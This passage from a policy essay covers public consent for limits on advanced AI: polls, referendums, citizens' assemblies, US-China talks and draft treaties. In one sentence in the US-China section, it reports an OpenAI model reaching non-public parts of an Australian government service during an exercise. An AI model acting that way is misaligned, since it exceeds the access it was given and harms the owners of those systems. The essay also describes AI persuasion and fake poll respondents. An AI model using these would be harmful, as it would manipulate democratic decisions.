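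The results vary much more when pollsters ask what anyone should do about it. In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with 63% support among Republicans. Later that month, Quinnipiac University gave adults four options for what AI companies should do. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. The Egyptian news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that another 14% chose the current pace and 5% a faster one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*,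 on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely.

Chance can't explain a gap between 68% and 30%. For a simple random sample of 1,300 people, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1300) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 percentage points. Likely voters also differ a little from adults in general, but the questions differ more. Data for Progress asked people to support or oppose a single proposal, so those who would have preferred a mere slowdown had to choose between a pause and nothing. Quinnipiac gave people a middle option, and more of them chose it than any other, though slightly less than half. The Data for Progress question also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so nobody can tell from the 68% how many people wanted each. And stopping AI "completely" is a much harsher idea than stopping it until it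 has passed a test.

Either side can therefore quote the same survey accurately to support its position. A campaigner can add Quinnipiac's first two answers together and report that 77% want AI stopped or slowed, while a company can report that 70% didn't choose to stop it.

Answers to questions about the danger depend just as much on wording. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". A poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These figures are compatible, because somebody who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty might be somewhat concerned about it without calling it high.

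Polls are least informative about an agreement with China. According to El Balad, 81% in the Quinnipiac survey put safety ahead of leading the race for innovation, but 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly fewer than half called competition with China extremely or very important, a figure that may be lower only because it excludes people who think it somewhat important. CBS found that most Americans want to develop AI faster than China does. None of these questions measures support for a joint limit. A person who wants AI slower and wants to stay ahead of China could welcome a treaty that slowed both countries equally but reject one that let China catch up. To measure support for a treaty, a pollster would have to describe its terms, including foreign inspectors in American data centres and what would happen if one side cheated. Support might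 well fall as respondents heard the less comfortable details.

Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, sums up the American surveys as showing that nearly eight in ten people think regulation is urgent, with little consensus on what it should be or who should be in charge of it. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, likewise thinks polling gives only broad indicators, which seems right. The surveys are good evidence that Americans don't want AI development to continue at its present pace or to be left to the companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents trusted the companies' leaders little or not at all. But the surveys offer little support for any particular threshold, such as 10^26 operations, because respondents answer within seconds and few of them have ever had a reason to think about one.

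### A ban that ends with public buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

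The public would get a veto over lifting the ban, but the statement doesn't say who would count as the public or how anyone would know that it had agreed. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute released with the statement, 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That figure combines people who might agree to lift the ban after a convincing demonstration with people who never would.

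A poll would be the cheapest way to measure public support, but it is easy to abuse. Suppose the rule required 60% support in a survey of 1,000 people, and true support was 57%. A single poll would reach 60% by luck about 3% of the time. A company that could commission 20 polls and submit the best one would have over a 40% chance of passing, and it could also choose the wording of the question. A law that relied on polls would have to fix the question, the pollster and the date in advance. Preferably, it would also require the same result twice, a year or more apart, because people can't withdraw their consent once a superintelligence exists.

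The choice of population matters even more. An American poll would leave out 96% of the people who would bear the risk. A world poll could reach 60% with almost every American opposed. Requiring a majority in every country would give each a veto, including countries where people can't safely tell a stranger what they think of government policy. These questions may have been left open to attract signatures, which is reasonable for a petition, but nobody could put the statement into a statute without settling them.

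### Zwentendorf

A referendum fixes the question, the electorate and the date. Voters have used one at least once to stop a technology that engineers had already built. By 1978 Austria had finished its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf. Opposition had grown during construction, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat who supported the plant, put the law authorising its operation to a national vote on 5 November. About 64% of the electorate took part. They rejected the law by 1,606,308 votes to 1,576,839, or 50.5% to 49.5%, a result that would have been reversed if 15,000 opponents had voted in favour instead.

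The plant never opened. In December the Austrian parliament banned the use of nuclear fission to generate electricity, and in 1999 it added the ban to the constitution. The limit has lasted even though the vote was very close, partly because the politicians who lost treated the result as final.

It is less clear exactly what the voters decided. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave some conservatives who were comfortable with nuclear power a reason to vote no. He stayed, and his party increased its majority the following year. Austria later built a coal-fired station nearby that used some of the grid connections meant for the reactor, though the ballot had not asked voters which source of electricity they would accept in place of nuclear power.

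Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power shows how much the choice of options matters. All three options ended in phasing nuclear power out, so voters who wanted to keep it indefinitely had nothing to vote for. The two options that let Sweden first finish and use the reactors it had planned together won about 58% of the vote. The referendum was advisory, and 30 years later parliament allowed new reactors to replace the old ones.

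Zwentendorf shows that voters can stop a technology even after the money has been spent. But Austria lost little by acting alone. A reactor across the border gave its neighbours no military advantage, and nobody could copy the plant and run it elsewhere. A country that voted to keep a finished AI model off the market would also have to guard the model's files, and a rival might release an equivalent model within months.

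### A vote on AI in America

The United States has never held a national referendum, and its Constitution provides no way to hold a binding one. About half the states let citizens put a law on the ballot by collecting signatures. One of them is California, where several leading AI developers are based. Californians could in principle cap training runs without waiting for their legislature or Congress.

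A ballot measure to cap AI capability would probably draw an expensive campaign. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent more than $200 million to persuade Californians to exempt their drivers from a state employment law, and won with about 59% of the vote. A cap passed this way would also be hard to adjust. California's legislature generally can't amend a law that voters have passed unless the law permits it, so a fixed compute threshold might stay in place long after better training methods had made it useless. Drafters could avoid this by asking voters to approve the principle and letting an agency update the number, an approach Congress could also take.

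The closest Americans have come so far to voting on AI was on 3 November 2026, when towns and counties voted on whether to restrict data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reports that nearly 40 towns rejected projects. The counts are compatible because CNBC counted all the measures, while Capital B counted only places that voted against the industry. The industry won in Harwood, North Dakota, which leaves 40 measures, and the number of towns would be slightly lower if any town voted on more than one.

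The industry lost badly by any count, but these votes are weak evidence about capability limits. The opponents talked mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and a person can object to a noisy data centre nearby while wanting AI to advance as fast as possible. In the ABC poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres, twice the share that saw a high risk of extinction, and even more opposed them in their own communities. Places where nobody had organised against a project didn't vote. A town that refuses a data centre also doesn't limit how capable anyone's model can be, since the developer can build in the next county. If enough towns refuse, computing will become scarcer and more expensive, which might slow AI development a little, but that would be a side effect of what people voted for.

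### How a citizens' assembly works

Unlike a poll or referendum, a citizens' assembly gives its members time and help to form an opinion. Organisers usually invite a large random sample of households and then draw the members by lottery from those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education, region and sometimes attitudes to the subject. They pay members for their time. Over several weekends the members hear experts and campaigners from different sides, question them, talk in small groups with a trained facilitator, and vote on recommendations. The OECD had counted almost 600 such bodies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*, which also describes the slower pace of deliberation as an advantage.

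A citizens' assembly chosen by lottery may still not represent the public. If organisers invite 20,000 households and 800 people volunteer, the draw can correct for age or education, but not for whatever made 4% of households say yes. An assembly of 100 members also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a vote of 85 to 15 shows which way the whole population would have gone after the same study, as long as the briefing was fair, but a vote of 55 to 45 doesn't.

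An assembly also needs a mandate. Ovadya and colleagues call the question put to its members the "remit", and note that a sponsor can make the answer binding for a fixed period, such as two years, or until some condition is met. At level 4 of their scale of public processes, which runs from advice to full control, an authority commits in advance to convene a binding process whenever a stated event occurs. For AI, the event could be a developer's notice that it plans to cross a compute threshold. This would at least prevent the authority from consulting the public only when it expected to agree with the result.

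Governments have treated the recommendations of citizens' assemblies very differently. In Ireland, 99 citizens studied the constitutional ban on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended replacing it. Parliament put the change to a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters approved. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some, and his government weakened others. The Irish assembly had no more legal power than the French one, but its main recommendation went to a referendum, and politicians couldn't weaken the result.

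### Cambridge judges recombinant DNA

A panel of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, once had to decide something close to a capability limit. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. Some biologists feared that a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease, while others thought this far-fetched. After two crowded public hearings, the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended the halt. The city manager appointed eight residents to advise the council. They included a structural engineer, a physician and a nun who worked in a hospital, but nobody who did research in the field.

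The panel met for about four months, heard more than 100 hours of evidence and discussion, and staged a mock trial in which scientists on opposing sides cross-examined each other. In January 1977 it recommended unanimously that the research go ahead, with safeguards beyond those the federal government required, such as more monitoring and a city committee to oversee the work. The council made the recommendations law in February. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

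The episode is evidence that ordinary people, given a say over a frightening technology, won't necessarily ban it. It also shows that laypeople can handle a technical dispute when the remit is narrow and they have months to spend on it. However, the city manager chose the members, so the panel was not a citizens' assembly in the modern sense. Its task was also easier in some ways than an AI assembly's would be. Molecular biologists published their methods, while frontier AI developers keep theirs secret. A few months' delay hurt Harvard's prestige somewhat, but nobody thought it would decide a contest between great powers.

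### Assemblies on AI

Several public deliberations on AI have already taken place, mostly on milder questions than whether to limit its capabilities. In November 2023 the British nonprofit Connected by Data recruited 11 people by lottery to follow events around the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. This People's Panel on AI recommended, among other things, a global governing body of citizens, independent experts and governments. Eleven people can't represent a country, but the panel had no stake in diplomacy and still thought the problem needed an international body.

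Companies have run much bigger exercises. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, and that two later forums on generative AI each involved more than 1,000. Participants in the first generative AI forum, who came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, were broadly content for chatbots to remember past conversations and behave like people, provided users knew about it. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten prototypes for gathering public input, chosen from nearly 1,000 applications. Landemore, who advised that programme, thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses from its exercise with about 1,000 Americans to train a model it released.

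These exercises show that large numbers of people will discuss AI seriously, but they show much less about whether those people could set a capability limit, since nobody asked them to. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that assemblies are suited to answering questions about values and acceptable risk, setting limits on what officials may do in an emergency, and later reviewing whether an institution acted legitimately, but not to diagnosing technical incidents.

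Acceptable risk is the most useful item on that list, because members of Congress have so far avoided it. An assembly could spend a month considering whether people would accept one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe, or one in a million, in exchange for earlier medical treatments. Legislators could cite its answer, and engineers could use it as a target. If an assembly had agreed on limits to emergency powers in advance, outsiders would also have had a standard for judging the suspension of Fable 5.

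### A witness that rivals could believe

The most ambitious proposals would give an assembly a role at the international level. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) argued that a global assembly could bring the public into a debate that had mostly left it out. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for which Connected by Data provides the interim secretariat, wants citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. In July 2026 it sent recommendations for the next UN dialogue on the subject.

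*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, proposes a more specific job for such an assembly, as a trusted witness to an agreed slowdown. The paper starts from the pledges Amodei and Altman made in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Such evaluators could report whether a laboratory was keeping to an agreed pace, but the laboratories would engage them and define the risk thresholds they used. Landemore and Tang argue that this arrangement can't reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. They see slowing down together as mainly a problem of trust, which they compare to a stag hunt, and think the parties need both verification and a witness they all believe. The citizens' assembly they propose for this role would represent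 humanity's diversity and be independent of both the frontier laboratories and national governments.

The reasoning about evaluators is persuasive. If an American firm hired by OpenAI certifies the company as compliant, officials in Beijing learn very little. People drawn by lot from around the world at least have no shares in the company and no post in either government, and if the lottery is honest, neither side can fill the assembly with its supporters.

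An international citizens' assembly seems better suited to deciding what counts as a breach of a limit on AI training than to detecting one. A farmer from Kenya or a teacher from Brazil can't tell from a server log whether a training run exceeded 10^27 operations. Members would have to rely on technical inspectors, so their word would add credibility only if they had some control over the inspection, for instance by choosing the inspectors, setting the thresholds and questioning both in public. Chinese officials would have to believe that the members had seen the real evidence from American laboratories, and American officials would have to believe that members from China could report a breach by their own government. Neither government has shown much willingness to open its most sensitive computing sites to anyone.

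A month earlier, Landemore had set out a slower and broader process. It builds on *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (2023), a proposal she made with the researcher Andrew Sorota and Tang. Within months, companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and never do. Models would draft a statement from the answers, broken down by region where people disagreed. Next, people would deliberate with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly convened by the UN. The global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the result. If time ran out, the earlier drafts would still exist.

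She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy because it would come from a large but possibly unrepresentative part of humanity, though she points out that men alone wrote most early democratic constitutions and later generations corrected this. She also expects the models to distort what people tell them, citing an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society.

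### Power, agenda and removal

One objection to any such body is that nobody has to obey it. Landemore compares the force of her global constitution to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite, so states that ignore it damage their reputations. She adds that states and companies that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips, but concedes that many signatories violate the Declaration daily. The comparison is not very reassuring, since the Declaration took decades to gain its influence and there may be much less time to limit AI. Excluding a country from chip supplies also requires a government willing to do it. An assembly would have more force if legislatures agreed beforehand to vote on its conclusions by a deadline, or if a treaty adopted its threshold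 unless the parties rejected it.

Control of the agenda is a more fundamental problem. Lovely objects that companies ask the public how to adjust AI but never whether to build it. He has publicly asked Amodei whether any country's citizens' assembly or "Brexit-scale referendum" would choose to allow recursive self-improvement, and he clearly expects the answer to be no. He may be too confident, since the Cambridge residents could have recommended a ban but chose safeguards instead. Members of a company forum on how chatbots should behave, however, don't have the option of recommending a ban. An assembly could guard against this kind of control if it had the power to rewrite its remit and call its own witnesses. The organisers would still choose the first briefing, which is a reason to have people from opposing sides approve it.

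Voters also can't remove the members of a citizens' assembly. The philosophical dispute is partly about what it means to represent someone. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* connects the enthusiasm for assemblies with an old ideal that a representative body should be a miniature of the nation. Mirabeau compared such a body in 1789 to a map drawn to scale. The essay draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who pointed out that resembling people is different from acting for them. You can ask representatives to justify a decision, but it makes little sense to ask them to justify their age or occupation. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* makes a harsher complaint in a review of Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians*, which proposes replacing elected politicians altogether. The reviewer argues that her attempt to rescue democracy would remove what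 makes it democratic.

Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, argues in Denizen's *Citizens assemblies* that people who can't stand for re-election don't need campaign money and have less reason to please lobbyists. This is an advantage on AI, where a single fund raised $125 million in a year to influence elections. But lobbyists can instead target the permanent staff who write the briefings and choose the experts, and members who go home after six weekends may never have to defend what they did. The objection that members are unaccountable is much stronger against an assembly that replaces a legislature than against one that advises it, because voters can still remove legislators who accept or ignore the advice.

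The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on lotteries and deliberation, and calls for more attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Once an assembly has dissolved, it can't punish a government that drops a promise, as parties, unions and campaign groups can. A cap it recommended would therefore still need organised supporters to get through Congress and survive there.

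### People who cannot speak freely

If a global assembly allocated 100 seats by population, about 18 would go to India, 17 to China and 4 to the United States. The US government might find it hard to accept a verdict on American companies from a body with four Americans. The Chinese government, which punishes dissent, could vet the Chinese members, coach them or threaten their families, and the other members would have no way to tell whether they were saying what they believed. Excluding Chinese members would be worse, because the Chinese government would be unlikely to trust the assembly's conclusions.

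Public deliberation is possible in China. In 2005, officials in Zeguo, a township in eastern China, invited about 235 randomly chosen residents to discuss which public works the town should pay for. The residents preferred sewage treatment to some of the showier projects, and the officials largely followed their ranking. This is a useful precedent, but the officials wanted to know what residents thought and had little to lose from finding out. The party leadership would be unlikely to allow the same candour about national AI strategy. Secret ballots and published totals without names would help somewhat.

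Landemore would run her fast online consultation on the platforms with the greatest reach, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, but their owners don't offer them in mainland China. She appeals to technology leaders in China to join. If they did, their models would interview Chinese citizens under censorship, and somebody would have to decide how to combine those answers with the rest.

### AI that persuades

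All of these methods assume that people make up their own minds, but AI systems have become very good at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford by Hackenburg and co-authors, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, so the effect is not limited to questionnaire answers.

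Chatbots seem to persuade people much more effectively when they do it openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

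The small covert effect is only partly reassuring, because a shift of 0.46 percentage points would have opened Zwentendorf. If half the voters in a contest that close used a chatbot that moved them by one point, the overall shift of half a point would be just enough to change the result. The large open effect is a bigger problem for the usual remedy of making the chatbot disclose what it is doing, because people in the experiment were moved most when the persuasion was open. But campaigns can see open persuasion and answer it, perhaps with AI of their own, so in a real referendum the two sides' effects might partly cancel out.

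AI systems can also answer polls themselves, as well as influence the people who do. The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) that an automated respondent could pass 99.8% of the checks pollsters use to catch careless or fake participants. He calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 election. A rule that lifted a ban on superintelligence once a poll showed enough support would give people a strong motive to fake answers. In-person interviews would be much safer but much more expensive.

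An assembly is easier to protect, since organisers know who the members are and can put speakers from both sides in front of them. But it also has few members to sway. In a body of 100, a shift of 21 points would be 21 votes, and members will presumably ask a chatbot at home about what they heard that day. A global online deliberation would probably use AI facilitators from the companies whose products it might restrict, which would make the conflict of interest worse. Organisers could use models from several developers, publish their instructions and keep transcripts for outsiders to check. For a referendum, a legislature could require developers to disclose how they instruct their chatbots to answer questions about the limit on the ballot, and let independent testers ask those questions throughout the campaign.

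## How governments negotiate limits and who is represented

A public that votes for a limit can bind only the developers within its own country's reach. To restrain developers elsewhere, its government has to negotiate with other governments. Two powers can negotiate alone, in which case they choose the agenda and either can block a deal. Or every state can take part, usually through the United Nations, where any government can raise a subject and a treaty normally binds only the states that ratify it. Both kinds of talks on AI are under way, but neither has produced a capability limit.

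### What Trump and Xi agreed

The current US-China talks on AI date from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first round in September as part of their trade consultations, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led that round.

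Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* as announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same two commitments but uses the term AI instead of SI.

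The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a term Trump thinks makes the technology sound fake. In the bills before Congress, superintelligence means a system that matches or outdoes people at most tasks, but the administration can use it to mean any AI. A joint promise to "control superintelligence" could therefore refer to a hypothetical system or to a chatbot already on sale.

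Both commitments are political promises that don't legally bind the governments, and neither list caps what anyone may build. The incident channel is also vague. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has specified which incidents are serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't cover who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

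A working channel between Washington and Beijing could be useful even without a limit. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would want to know within hours that nobody in Washington had ordered it. But the two governments can be much more precise when they want to be, as with China's plan at the same summit to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028.

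Bessent expected more from the next round. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, he said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not mention testing.

The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Pacific economies. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This official Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Bessent said on CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed about those. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written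 statement after the talks.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. An air-defence system that fires on incoming missiles by itself would break the first version but probably not the second. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target or that an officer approves a list of 500. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Joe Biden and Xi's agreement in Lima in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, was much narrower, but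 the White House at least put it in its written account.

The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published an outcome by early December, and it is unclear whether they met. Military contacts have been more regular, with working groups meeting twice in November. But the two sides had still not finished the memorandum on preventing military crises that they promised in September, partly because officials in the US administration disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries have discussed dangerous encounters at sea since the 1990s, whereas a cap on training would require the two sides to agree on something much newer and easier to hide.

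Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the September summit worthwhile because its working groups might keep disputes from escalating, though it produced no major breakthroughs. That seems a fair judgement of the whole year. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so the meetings do not look like first steps towards a cap. Three days before the leaders met, his Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

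### Processes open to many states

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year in a report meant to inform policy without prescribing any. Governments, companies and civil society can discuss the findings at the Dialogue. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against.

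Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly regardless of population, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts for as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Neither the UN's scientific panel on AI nor its Global Dialogue on AI Governance can limit how capable AI becomes. But the panel could tell governments that have no AI laboratories how dangerous the systems are, so that they don't have to rely on American or Chinese companies for that information.

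Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. A secretary-general can propose an agenda but can't make governments adopt it, and a year is short by UN standards. The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva that works by consensus, has not completed a treaty since the text of the nuclear test ban in 1996. For more than a decade, Pakistan alone has blocked its talks on material for nuclear weapons.

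Smaller groups can move faster by choosing their members. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

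Having companies sign makes sense for a promise to share information, because they have the information, but it would be a poor way to set a cap. A company that signs alongside a government has helped write the rule it will have to follow, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets it judge when the rule applies. Citizens affected by its models were represented only through six governments.

The United States signed a different AI declaration with nine other countries that month. When asked about it on 16 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that nobody should divide AI along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, as Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports. China has an interest in saying this because it would be outside many of those circles, but governments in Africa and Latin America have often made the same complaint.

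The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has gone furthest towards binding law. It opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe, including the United States and Japan, took part in the negotiations and later signed. Companies and campaign groups could observe the main committee, but early in the talks governments moved the drafting into a group that only states could attend, reportedly because the United States insisted on it.

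The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it takes effect. More than a dozen governments had signed it by the end of 2025, but it was not yet in force. It sets no capability limit. It also doesn't require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence.

That exemption would defeat a cap on training, because a government could declare its largest training run a national security project. A government can set different rules for a police camera and a military drone because they are different machines, but the same large model can write essays and find flaws in an enemy's networks. A capability limit would have to cover both military and non-military AI, but the UN panel and Dialogue cover only non-military AI, and the understanding Bessent reported from Shenzhen covers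 only military AI.

### Who would hold power under the draft treaties

Private researchers have drafted the kind of agreement that governments have avoided. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and have inspectors monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone whose hardware has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

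The figure of 16 chips follows roughly from the cap. An H100 can do about 4×10^14 useful operations per second in training, so 16 of them would need

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4×10^14) ≈ 1.6×10^8 seconds,

or about five years, to reach the limit. An unregistered cluster below that size could break the rule only very slowly.

The cap is low, at a tenth of the EU's threshold. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023 with 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, took an estimated 8.4×10^23 operations and would only just have been legal. People could keep using existing models judged safe. This exemption makes the halt easier to accept, but it favours the countries that have such models. An American or Chinese company could keep selling a system trained with 10^26 operations, while a Brazilian company could not train a rival.

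A coalition led by the United States and China would run the arrangement, with a technical body to track chips and check how their owners use them. Power would therefore lie with the two governments whose companies created most of the danger. The practical reason is that a halt would fail if either government refused to join. But the parties would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, and whoever defined such research could decide what scientists in many countries may study.

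*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), a book by MIRI's founder and its president, came with a draft treaty along similar lines. The book suggests monitoring from an even lower threshold, about eight of the best chips of 2024. Both texts aim for a worldwide halt and leave little room for a country that wants to assess the risk itself.

Governments would need to lower the cap often as training methods improve. If the operations needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 10^24 in ten years and become legal under an unchanged cap. If the United States and China both had to agree to any change, either could loosen the limit in practice by refusing to lower it. A majority vote would prevent this, but both countries would have to accept that others could outvote them on the future of a major industry.

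Ending the halt raises a similar problem. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, and somebody has to judge when that is. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies most treaty law, the parties can end any treaty if all of them consent. Two governments could therefore end a pact between them without anyone else having a say. If the text allows withdrawal, one government may be able to end it alone. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a state leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced that it was leaving in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

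States that never join are the hardest case. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and a coalition that controlled the supply of advanced chips could refuse to sell them to outsiders. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further, arguing that if a country insisted on building a dangerous data centre, the others should be prepared to destroy it, with air strikes if necessary. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, such a strike would be ordinary self-defence, but if the danger is much smaller, a few governments would be bombing a country over a risk estimate it had reasonable grounds to reject, under a treaty it had not signed.

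### How existing agencies vote

The agencies that enforce nuclear and chemical weapons rules have already had to decide how much extra power to give the most important states. Both favor them when allocating seats, but neither gives any state a veto. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a 35-member Board of Governors. The outgoing Board names 13 members, chiefly the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) divides the 41 seats on its Executive Council among regions, with some going to the countries with the largest chemical industries.

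| Body | Members | Votes usually needed for an important decision | Can one state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 | A majority of those voting | No |
| OPCW Executive Council | 41 | Two-thirds of all members, or 28 | No |
| UN Security Council | 15 | Nine, with no veto | Yes, any of five |
| Meeting of the parties to the Montreal Protocol (tightening controls) | All parties | Two-thirds of those voting, with majorities of both rich and developing countries | No |

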